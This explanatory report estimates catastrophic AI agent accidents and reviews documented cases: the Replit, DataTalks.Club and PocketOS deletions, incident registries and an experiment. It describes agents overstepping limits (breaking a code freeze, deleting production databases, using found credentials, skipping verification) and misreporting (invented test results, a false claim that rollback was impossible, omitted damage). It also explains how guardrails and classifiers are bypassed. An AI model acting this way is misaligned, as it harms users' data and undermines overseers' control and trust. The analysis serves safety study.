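# From Destructive AI Agent Mishaps to Catastrophic Accidents: How to Judge the Extrapolation

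## What agents can damage and what a forecast has to estimate

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system that generates text) chooses which software tools to use and then acts on the results. Companies and private users employ agents to write and run code, manage servers, sort files and move money. Because the tools work on real systems, a wrong choice can delete a database or send a payment to a stranger, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer would only mislead its reader. Such mishaps are now common enough that Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files they could access.

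Many of these events are small. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's model Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He later recovered the files through Dropbox. Whether an event of this size is evidence about accidents that could kill dozens of people depends first on how an agent causes damage.

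### How an agent turns a request into actions

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, places the user's request in a longer text called the prompt, together with descriptions of the available tools, the list of folders the agent may change, and instructions on when to ask the user for permission. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a command. The model cannot touch a file itself, so the harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which may take hundreds of rounds.

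All the information the model has about a given session is in that text. If a directory listing doesn't show that other people share a folder, the model has to ask, check or guess. The text also has a maximum length, and when a session approaches it, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, a step developers call compaction. Zhong and colleagues found reports in which compaction dropped a user's instruction and the agent carried on without it.

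Before a tool call runs, the harness allows it, refuses it or asks the user, depending on a setting called the permission mode. The usual guardrails, as Zhong and colleagues describe them, are rules for the harness's own file tools, filters that compare shell commands with a list of patterns, and sandboxes that restrict which files a command can reach. The shell, which runs typed commands on the operating system, offers the most ways around these guardrails because it can start almost any program. A filter that blocks the standard delete command will not stop a short Python script that deletes the same file. Sandboxes have gaps too. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool, and that tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits.

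People who must approve every command soon stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a permission mode meant to avoid this, where a second model, called the action classifier, allows or blocks the riskier tool calls instead of a person. Harmless calls, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder run without this check.

The harness only decides whether a call can be sent. What the call can then do depends on credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens by which a system recognizes an authorized user. An agent on a personal computer normally runs with its user's privileges, so it can delete whatever the user can. A remote database or payment service will generally carry out requests from anyone with a valid key, even if the owner issued that key for a narrower job. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident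 log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens it might use. The possible damage therefore extends to everything the agent can access with the credentials within its reach, which may be much more than the task requires.

Software companies try to contain mistakes by testing changes on a staging system, a copy kept separate from production, the live system that customers use. This separation can fail because a key may be valid for both systems, and a single identifier may be all that distinguishes a harmless deletion from a ruinous one. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an incident in which an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software firm for rental companies. The agent's later explanation, quoted by the identity-verification company Sumsub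 (2026), was that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. This is a wrong-target error, in which an agent applies a permitted kind of action to the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount.

### Accidents, attacks, misuse and the pursuit of power

The same deletion can have very different causes. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. In overeager behavior, the agent serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized, for instance by deleting something that stood in the way. In an honest mistake, it misjudges how far the effects of its action will reach. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. The fourth reason is misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own, and this category includes the deliberate pursuit of power. The list excludes misuse,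 where the user wants the harm, because it covers only actions that the user did not want.

In this report, only overeager behavior and honest mistakes count as accidents. Some incident collections mix these with other events. The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include prompt injection and demonstrated exploits as well as accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates them by reserving the label "safety failure" for events that no adversary triggered, which covers 92 of its 487 records. It also records whether the agent itself acted or a person acted on the agent's output, and whether a real party suffered harm or a researcher only demonstrated that harm was possible.

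The hardest distinction to draw is between overeagerness and the pursuit of power. An agent that searches for spare credentials to finish its user's task looks, from outside, much like one that gathers access for its own ends. Anthropic classes the behavior as overeager because the user's task explains it, and wrote that it did not then see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. The distinction matters to a forecast because an attacker or a power-seeking agent can choose its moment and target to do the most harm, and will look for whatever the checks do not cover. Accidents are not selected for maximum harm, though an overeager agent may still bypass a check. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent's software release failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped verification.

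### Where "catastrophic" begins

A calculation needs a numerical threshold for "catastrophic", and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, provides one. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Property may be intangible, so destroyed data can presumably count.

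The Act then narrows the definition to three kinds of conduct by the model. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. On a plain reading, an agent that deleted a hospital group's medication records because it mistook them for a test copy would have done none of these things, no matter how many patients died. One could argue that an agent that disregards an instruction has evaded control, but "evading" suggests more than a mistake.

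This report therefore uses the Act's numbers but not its list of conduct. Here, a catastrophic accident means an unintended event, caused by neither an attacker nor a power-seeking agent, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in property damage or loss in a single incident. The Act does not define "single incident". If one faulty model update led thousands of agents to make the same deletion on the same day, it would be reasonable to count that as one incident because the deletions had one cause. A thousand unrelated losses of a million dollars each would not qualify, even though they total a billion dollars.

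Known mishaps fall well below this threshold, though nobody can rank them properly. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few of their sources gave usable figures. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) reports that a bug at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, made one of its assets look far too cheap and set off mass liquidations. The threshold is about 560 times that loss. Moonwell is an imperfect example because the fault lay in code that an AI system had helped write, not in an agent's own tool call. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes a closer match, a bot that responded to a social media plea for a small donation by sending everything it held. Nobody could reverse the transfer, but the bot could not lose more than its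 wallet contained.

Some reports involve larger sums. The Decoder's *One company reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month* repeats a claim about an unnamed firm that had set no limits on its employees' use. If true, that is half the threshold, but the firm spent the money on a service rather than losing it to a destructive action. Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for six hours. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal page. The account doesn't estimate the value of the lost orders. None of these reports mentions a death.

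A gap of several hundredfold is reassuring about the systems that agents have damaged so far, but less informative about the systems they may reach next, because the loss depends on what an agent's credentials let it access. The same mistaken deletion can erase a professor's syllabus or a bank's ledger.

### The five factors

A forecast has to connect frequent small errors with a rare large loss. It can do so by following a dangerous action through the stages at which it may still come to nothing:

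**expected severe accidents = exposure × rate of destructive attempts × share missed by checks × share unrecoverable × share above the severity threshold**

The result is the average number of catastrophic accidents to expect over some period, such as a year.

*Exposure* is the number of agent actions or sessions in which an error could occur. It has to use the same unit as the next factor. One session may contain hundreds of tool calls, so multiplying a rate per session by a number of calls gives a meaningless result.

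The *rate of destructive attempts* is how often, per action or per session, an agent tries to delete, overwrite, spend or disable something that the user did not want to lose. It includes attempts that a guardrail stops and excludes deletions that the user asked for.

The *share missed by checks*, or miss rate, is the proportion of those attempts that get past every safeguard, such as a human approver, a filter, a sandbox or an action classifier. Attempts that the safeguards stop are near misses, which newspapers seldom report.

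The *share unrecoverable* is the proportion of completed actions that leave damage which no backup, rollback, refund or repair reverses. Damage includes any resulting harm, not only lost data. If a hospital restores its records after a day but patients die in the meantime, the damage is unrecoverable.

The *share above the severity threshold* is the proportion of unrecoverable losses that exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars. It depends mostly on what the agent controls. For catastrophic accidents, this factor has the least direct evidence, because the mishaps described above all fall below the threshold.

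### Why the factors are not independent

The formula is *N = E × a × m × u × s*, where the letters stand for the five factors. It is an identity, so it holds without assuming that the factors are independent, provided that each share is measured only among the cases that remain after the previous stage. This means *m* is a share of actual destructive attempts, *u* is a share of attempts that passed the checks, and *s* is a share of losses that nobody could repair. The product becomes unreliable when a forecaster takes *a* from a laboratory test, *m* from one company's classifier and *u* from a collection of public reports, and multiplies them as though they described the same actions.

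Agents work in many settings, so the correct total is the sum of the products for each setting: *N = Σ Eᵢ aᵢ mᵢ uᵢ sᵢ*. Multiplying the averages gives a different answer whenever the factors vary together. For any two factors *x* and *y*, the average of *xy* equals the average of *x* times the average of *y*, plus their covariance, which is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. When the covariance is positive, multiplying the averages understates the danger.

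There are good reasons to expect positive links between the factors, because exposure affects two of the others as well as entering the product itself. More actions mean more requests for approval, and Zhong and colleagues found that users who face too many uninformative prompts end up allowing everything, so greater exposure raises the miss rate. Long sessions also bring on compaction, which can remove the instruction that would have prevented an attempt.

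The same ambiguity can also lead an agent to attempt a dangerous action and a classifier to miss it. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that in most cases the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) does not mention overwriting the project's history, but both the agent and the classifier can misread a phrase like this as permission to do so. A second check that relies on the same ambiguous instruction therefore catches fewer of the agent's dangerous actions than its average miss rate suggests.

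A destructive action that goes unnoticed can become unrecoverable if the agent can also delete the backup. Programmers use Git, which records earlier versions of their files, to undo mistakes. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps this record in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete along with everything else. The same error can destroy both data and its backup wherever one credential gives access to both.

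One important link probably runs the other way, because organizations with more to lose tend to supervise more closely. Anthropic warns that its classifier is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If operators follow such advice, the settings with the highest *s* will have the lowest *m*, and multiplying averages will overstate the danger. The available samples give little evidence of how far operators follow it, since Anthropic drew its overeager test cases from its own employees' coding sessions, and Zhong and colleagues studied agents working on their users' files. A miss rate from either kind of work may not hold in a hospital or a power company.

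## Documented cases of destructive agent actions

For most agent mishaps, the only record is a social media post and the news stories that repeat it. Three deletions of production databases are better documented because the owner of the data wrote a long account each time. In two of these cases, the company that hosted the database also responded publicly, so readers can compare the two sides.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

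Replit is a browser-based service where customers describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it, a practice called "vibe coding". In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours trying to build a commercial application with it. The agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack (2025).

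The agent could edit the application's code and run commands on its database. SaaStr later conceded that the preview version, where Lemkin tried out changes, had no database of its own. The agent's commands during development therefore acted on the live records. Lemkin had assumed that the databases were separate.

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that on 17 July, the eighth day of the project and before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false test reports. He declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes a further instruction to make no changes without his explicit permission. Replit offered no way to lock the code or the database, so the agent could still change them. The AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin's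 complaint that nobody could enforce a freeze in applications of this kind.

On the ninth day Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr writes that the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries returned no results. That detail seems to come from the agent's later explanation.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his post quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the feature and said it covered database changes. If Lemkin had trusted the agent, he might have given up on data that a standard feature could restore. Recovery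 can therefore depend on what the user knows as well as on what backups exist.

SaaStr calls the false statement part of an attempt to conceal the deletion, but the agent may have lacked the right information. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had no access to the relevant internal documents. The agent also readily admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked about it. The invented data that encouraged talk of a cover-up dates from the day before the deletion.

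Masad's other statement is the best evidence that the deletion happened. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and he called this unacceptable. A company has little reason to admit to a failure that didn't happen. The confirmation matters because Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim to have deleted the database, and would have found it was false. He may have been thinking of the claim about the rollback, but taken literally, his remark casts doubt on whether the deletion happened.

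Lemkin did not publish his prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check which instructions were in the agent's context when it ran the commands. The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for the database of a hastily built personal project. The records described real people and companies, but the accounts don't mention any customer who depended on the application. The often-repeated detail of eleven warnings in capital letters is also uncertain, because SaaStr connects them with the freeze, while the post quoted by the AI Incident Database is about code changes that Lemkin had not requested.

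### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose courses have taught data engineering and machine learning to more than 100,000 people. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did the work with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written configuration. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command removes everything on that list.

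Terraform already managed the DataTalks.Club course platform. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev recalls that Claude advised him to keep the new site separate, but that he added it to the existing setup anyway to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also let the agent run Terraform commands, including those that change or delete live systems. The agent used an "auto-approve" option, which skips Terraform's confirmation prompt.

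Grigorev made the first error by leaving the state file on his old computer when he recently switched to a new one, so Terraform started from an empty list and began to build everything again. He noticed that it was creating far too many resources, asked why, and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to identify the new resources and delete only those.

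While the agent worked on this, Grigorev gave it the archived Terraform folder from his old computer so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the archived one, which Grigorev did not notice. It then told him that it could not finish with the AWS tool and would run "terraform destroy" instead, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this logical and let it continue. The archived state file described the whole course platform, so the command deleted the platform.

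Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but doesn't quite explain the deletion. If the state file had still listed only the duplicates, the same command would presumably have removed only those. The archived file was dangerous because it accurately described the production system. The agent made what this report calls a wrong-target error, deleting resources other than the ones Grigorev had authorized it to delete.

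The command removed the database, the private network and the servers behind the platform. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS made an automatic backup every night at 2 a.m., and Grigorev could see in the event log that the latest one had run, but he couldn't open it. AWS support later confirmed that the deletion request had covered the automatic backups too.

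Around midnight, Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 percent to his AWS costs. Within an hour, AWS staff had found a copy of the database in their own systems that was not visible in his account. They restored it about a day after the deletion, and one table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. If they had failed, he thought he might piece together the data for the course then in progress, but he would have lost the records of the older courses for good.

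Little about this case is in dispute, partly because Grigorev blames himself. But the evidence is weak because it all comes from him, including what AWS staff reportedly told him. He doesn't explain why AWS still held a copy after a request to delete everything, so other customers cannot assume that AWS would have one for them.

Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it. He caught the faulty command that created the duplicates because the long list of new resources looked wrong. An hour later he read the message announcing the destroy command and saw nothing wrong with it, because he still believed the state file listed only the duplicates. This kind of human check can fail even when the person reads the request and understands the tool.

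### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company, on a storage unit that Railway calls a volume.

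Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent then met a credential mismatch, meaning its login details did not match those the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It needed a token that Railway would accept and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume by its identification number.

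PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave access to everything else in the company's Railway account, including the production database. Railway's system accepted the deletion request without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, which Railway stored on the volume itself.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab explains that a volume deleted through the company's website could be recovered for 48 hours, while a deletion requested directly by a program took effect at once. The direct route existed for automated scripts, whose programmers had presumably decided beforehand what to delete, but an agent can use it for a deletion that no person has considered.

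Crane published his account the next day, more than 30 hours after the deletion. Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and his newest usable backup was three months old. He restored the service from that backup and spent the day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. News stories based their figures on the losses at this point. For instance, 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that PocketOS had lost three months of reservations.

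That loss was temporary. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post dated 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer was running again "with all their data". Railway had disaster backups at another site, which it keeps whether or not a customer sets up its own. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, restoring from them took about an hour. This figure must exclude the wait before the restoration, since Crane had no answer after 30 hours. Railway claims that every record came back, and Tom's Hardware also describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

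The OECD entry, an AI-generated summary, still gives the early version. It lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage but not the recovery. The 30 hours appear to be the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. By then his customers were already working from the old backup.

Recovering the data did not undo all the harm. The rental firms had already spent a Saturday without their bookings, and they and Crane lost hours to the repair. In the formula's terms, PocketOS lost almost no data permanently but still suffered some unrecoverable harm, which for the rental firms meant a weekend of disruption.

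The two companies still disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that the steps for creating one didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab describes apply to where a token works, not to which operations it permits. A narrower token might therefore have kept the agent out of production without stopping it from deleting volumes elsewhere.

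They also give different accounts of what happened to the ordinary backups. Crane believed the backups were gone, and Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable" on the website. He doesn't make clear whether they still existed or whether the recovery relied entirely on the disaster backups.

### Other losses

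Crane also lists earlier accidents with Cursor. In December 2025, he writes, an agent deleted files and shut down running programs after its user told it not to run anything, and a member of Cursor's staff acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning. Another user asked the agent to find duplicate articles and lost a dissertation, an operating system and personal data. Crane reports these cases second-hand and was in a dispute with Cursor when he compiled them, so they deserve less weight than his account of his own database.

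In the three database cases, someone else had a copy of the deleted data or could restore it. Payments can lack this protection. When the trading bot described in the previous section sent everything in its cryptocurrency wallet to a stranger, no intermediary could reverse the transfer.

In other stories, a mail assistant deleted messages when its user had asked only for suggestions, a shopping agent made a purchase without approval, and an agent ran up a large bill through repeated tool calls. The type of loss varies with the tools an agent can use. A calculation should include the reported sums and message counts only when a log, an invoice or the user's own account supports them.

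### What an agent's confession can establish

The Replit and PocketOS agents both produced long confessions, which journalists quoted widely. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. Such statements are not reliable evidence of the cause, because a model explains an action the same way it produces any other text, by continuing from the text in its context. That context always includes the user's question and usually includes the earlier commands and instructions, but the model may have no record of what led it to choose the action. Its explanation can sound equally convincing whether or not it is correct.

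According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. The agent said it had, and most of its answer repeated details from his question, including the lack of permission and the freeze. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of what it had done, it rated it 95 out of 100.

Some of the agent's statements can be checked. It wrote that it had deleted the data, which Masad confirmed, and that rollback was impossible, which was false. It also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but Lemkin had started the project only nine days earlier. Unless he had gathered the records long before, this was wrong too, and it sounds more like a stock phrase from an apology than a description of the project.

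The PocketOS agent's claim to have guessed about staging is harder to check. The agent began its confession by quoting an order never to guess, apparently from its instructions, and then admitted to guessing. The admission may be accurate, but a model with that order in its prompt could easily describe any unchecked action as a guess, even if it had never considered which environment the volume belonged to. Crane confirmed that the safety rules quoted in the confession matched his project's rules and Cursor's published instructions, so that part is reliable. The deletion request and Railway's response establish which volume the agent deleted, but not why the agent chose it.

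Text that an agent writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gives afterward. The DataTalks.Club agent gave its reason for using the destroy command in advance, so the reason was not influenced by hindsight or an angry question. The stated reason could still differ from whatever produced the choice.

### The same mistakes in a controlled experiment

An experiment from October 2026, reported in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), shows which parts of these accidents recur when researchers can record every command. The researchers gave agents ordinary maintenance tasks on the databases of an invented shop, which had production and staging areas. The agents ran on small open models, mostly with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The main study covered nine database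 systems and 9,468 trials, each limited to 15 rounds.

In one task, which resembled Lemkin's freeze, the agent only had to count cancelled orders, under an instruction that nothing could change until Monday. In 612 trials, no agent changed anything. This suggests that even small models can follow a freeze when the task gives them no reason to break it. The result is consistent with the Replit case, because Lemkin's agent was in the middle of a long project with a faulty application and so had more reason to write to the database.

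Confusion between production and staging was easier to reproduce. In the researchers' setup of Valkey, a database that keeps its data in numbered sections, every connection began in the section that held production data. Agents that meant to empty staging sometimes sent the command without switching sections first. With full access, agents permanently destroyed protected production data on Valkey in 57 trials, and this mistake accounted for 23 of them. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of layout contributed to the result, which means that an arbitrary setting can make an otherwise harmless command destructive.

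Across all nine systems, in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent losses, the agents destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, and the original survived. The instructions for one task encouraged this, because they said to remove everything not on a list, and the list did not mention the backup. The DataTalks.Club and PocketOS agents did much worse damage, deleting the original data along with the backup.

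The researchers also found that agents gave no usable report in at least 20 percent of the cases where they did damage, usually because they had already reached the limit of 15 rounds. In at least 4 percent of the reports they did write, agents failed to mention the change or denied it. Both figures are minimums because the automatic scoring accepted some misleading reports. A user who relies on the agent to report its own mistakes will therefore miss some of them, and may learn of the damage only after a recovery period has expired.

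The closest parallel to PocketOS came from agents with restricted permissions. The researchers had left an administrator's credential in one of the database tables, and in 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6 percent) the agent read it and used it, mostly to make a change that its own permissions did not allow. Agents came across the credential in only 106 trials, so they used it in about 23 percent of the trials where they saw it. The second rate is the relevant one for a company that, like PocketOS, has a powerful token in a file its agent may open. Kaya and colleagues did this analysis after seeing their results, and 20 of the 24 cases came from a single model, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the much larger models in the real accidents.

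## Checking incident reports and reading incident counts

Most reports of agent mishaps are harder to check than those of the three database deletions. Each report also contains several claims: somebody lost something, an agent gave the command, nobody had asked for it, and the loss was permanent. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

### The Swedish television season

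On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on the channel TV4 on 22 November. Its anonymous sources said that the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to the server holding the edited episodes, and that several hundred days of work were lost. The headline of *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) presented the deletion by an agent as fact, although TV4 had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of any AI involvement.

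The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's account changed during the day. Mia Lindqvist, the channel's programme director, first said that no AI agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TV4's own newsroom had initially repeated the AI story, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

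Many outlets kept the original version of the story. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* blames an agent in the headline and mentions the finding of human error only in the text. Two days after TV4's announcement, Infostart's *Az AI gondolt egyet, és törölt egy még be nem mutatott sorozatot* (2026) still reported that the AI had deleted the series. Infostart took the story from another Hungarian site, which took it from Cybernews. All these pages repeat the claim of Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, though a reader might count them as separate confirmations. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported the denial for television trade readers on 19 October.

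TV4's finding is not conclusive, because the channel kept the details of its investigation private and human error could include giving an agent too much access. Lindqvist's first statement would fit an employee deleting the files with the help of an AI tool, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that she did not rule out AI entirely. But the later statement rules out AI, and it comes from a named company that had investigated. Anyone counting agent accidents should leave this case out unless a server log shows that an agent deleted the files.

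The case is still useful evidence about recovery, because the backup failed no matter who gave the command. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff has to re-edit the season but not refilm it.

### The AWS outage and Amazon's tool

A 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, raises a different problem, because both sides agree that an AI tool was involved. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system the previous December. The agent reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment.

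Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the interruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. "AWS outage" suggests something much larger than Amazon describes.

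Amazon's explanation is mainly about who was at fault, and it is compatible with the newspaper's. The engineer's access was too broad, and the agent used it to delete something. Forecasters need both facts, since the first concerns the safeguards and the second the rate of destructive attempts. The comparison with a manual action is harder to accept without data. An engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment, but a forecast depends on whether engineers choose to do so as often as agents do, and one incident can't show that. It seems reasonable to count this as an agent's destructive action, take the size of the incident from Amazon, and note that the description of what the agent decided comes from anonymous sources.

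Errors in reports are common enough to matter. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, and they list the Swedish case as one of two that the sources contradicted. A forecaster can handle doubtful cases by calculating a result with and without them. Kumar and colleagues did something similar for Agent Incident Registry records in which the agent's role was debatable. Among records in which an agent acted, 33 percent involved actual harm, and reassigning the debatable ones gave figures from 27 to 42 percent.

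### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. They included a candidate only if they could retrieve a supporting page and quote a passage that established the event. They set aside 52 leads that failed this test. After they merged 115 duplicates, 487 records remained, covering 2022 to early September 2026.

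The quotation rule keeps out unsourced rumors, but a quotation shows only that somebody made a claim. An article repeating Aftonbladet's story could supply a quotation that satisfies the rule. One curator assigned the labels, and a second reviewer checked them all but could see the curator's choices, so nobody knows how often two people labeling independently would agree. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

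The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative system, such as a language model, itself took the action. A real party suffered harm in 81 of these, or 24 percent. Security researchers often publish a weakness they have demonstrated before anyone suffers from it. Such publications make up 285 of the 487 records, and only 5 of the 285 involve actual harm. The share with harm therefore falls when researchers publish more, so it does not measure the chance that an agent causes harm. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and without them the share would be 31 percent.

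Of the 92 failures without an adversary, 44 involve physical autonomous machines that do not use generative AI, and in another 10 the AI itself did not act. The remaining 38 are accidents of the kind discussed here, and 34 of them involved actual harm.

### Why the registry shows no effect of autonomy

Actual harm appears in 8 percent of records for approval-gated systems, where a person confirms consequential actions, and in 54 percent of records for fully autonomous ones. This gap does not show that removing human approval makes harm almost seven times as likely, because the underlying counts of harmful and total records support a different explanation.

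| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Accident without an adversary | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Weakness disclosed to or by a vendor | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
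| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Accidents usually become public because they harmed someone, while researchers publish weaknesses that have harmed nobody. Disclosures or demonstrations make up 23 of the 25 approval-gated records, while attacks or accidents make up 33 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. This difference in the type of record explains almost all of the difference in harm between the two groups. Among accidents alone, the share that caused harm is no higher for fully autonomous systems (13 of 16) than for approval-gated ones (1 of 1).

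Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalog as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of publication routes. This gave 42 percent for assistants, 41 percent for approval-gated systems, 34 percent for semi-autonomous ones and 45 percent for fully autonomous ones. They warn against reading much into these figures either, because some of the approval-gated groups have only one or two records.

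The registry doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how many actions agents took at each level of autonomy, and to compare systems that did similar work. The registry has neither. It also has little information on the later factors in the formula. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources have no information on how safeguards performed, and too few sources specify whether the damage was reversible.

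### What 547 complaints reveal about severity

Users of coding assistants report problems in public messages called GitHub issues. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 of these from the pages of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Three people then reviewed those and confirmed 547, all of which concern harm during ordinary use, without an attacker.

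Agents broke an explicit instruction in 221 cases, which was the most common problem. They carried out destructive operations in 134 cases and got around access limits in 100. A case could fall into more than one category. Of the confirmed failures, 170 led to data loss, and more than 65 percent arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures, or 60 percent, as high or critical, which are 4 and 5 on their scale of 1 to 5. A 4 means severe harm that takes extensive manual work to repair, and a 5 means immediate and irreversible harm. In one failure rated 5, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database costing $375 a month. When the developer noticed six months later, the bill was $2,400 instead of about $30. The threshold for a catastrophe here, a billion dollars, is more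 than 400,000 times as much. The ratings describe how bad a failure was for one developer's project, and "critical" has no connection with catastrophic risk.

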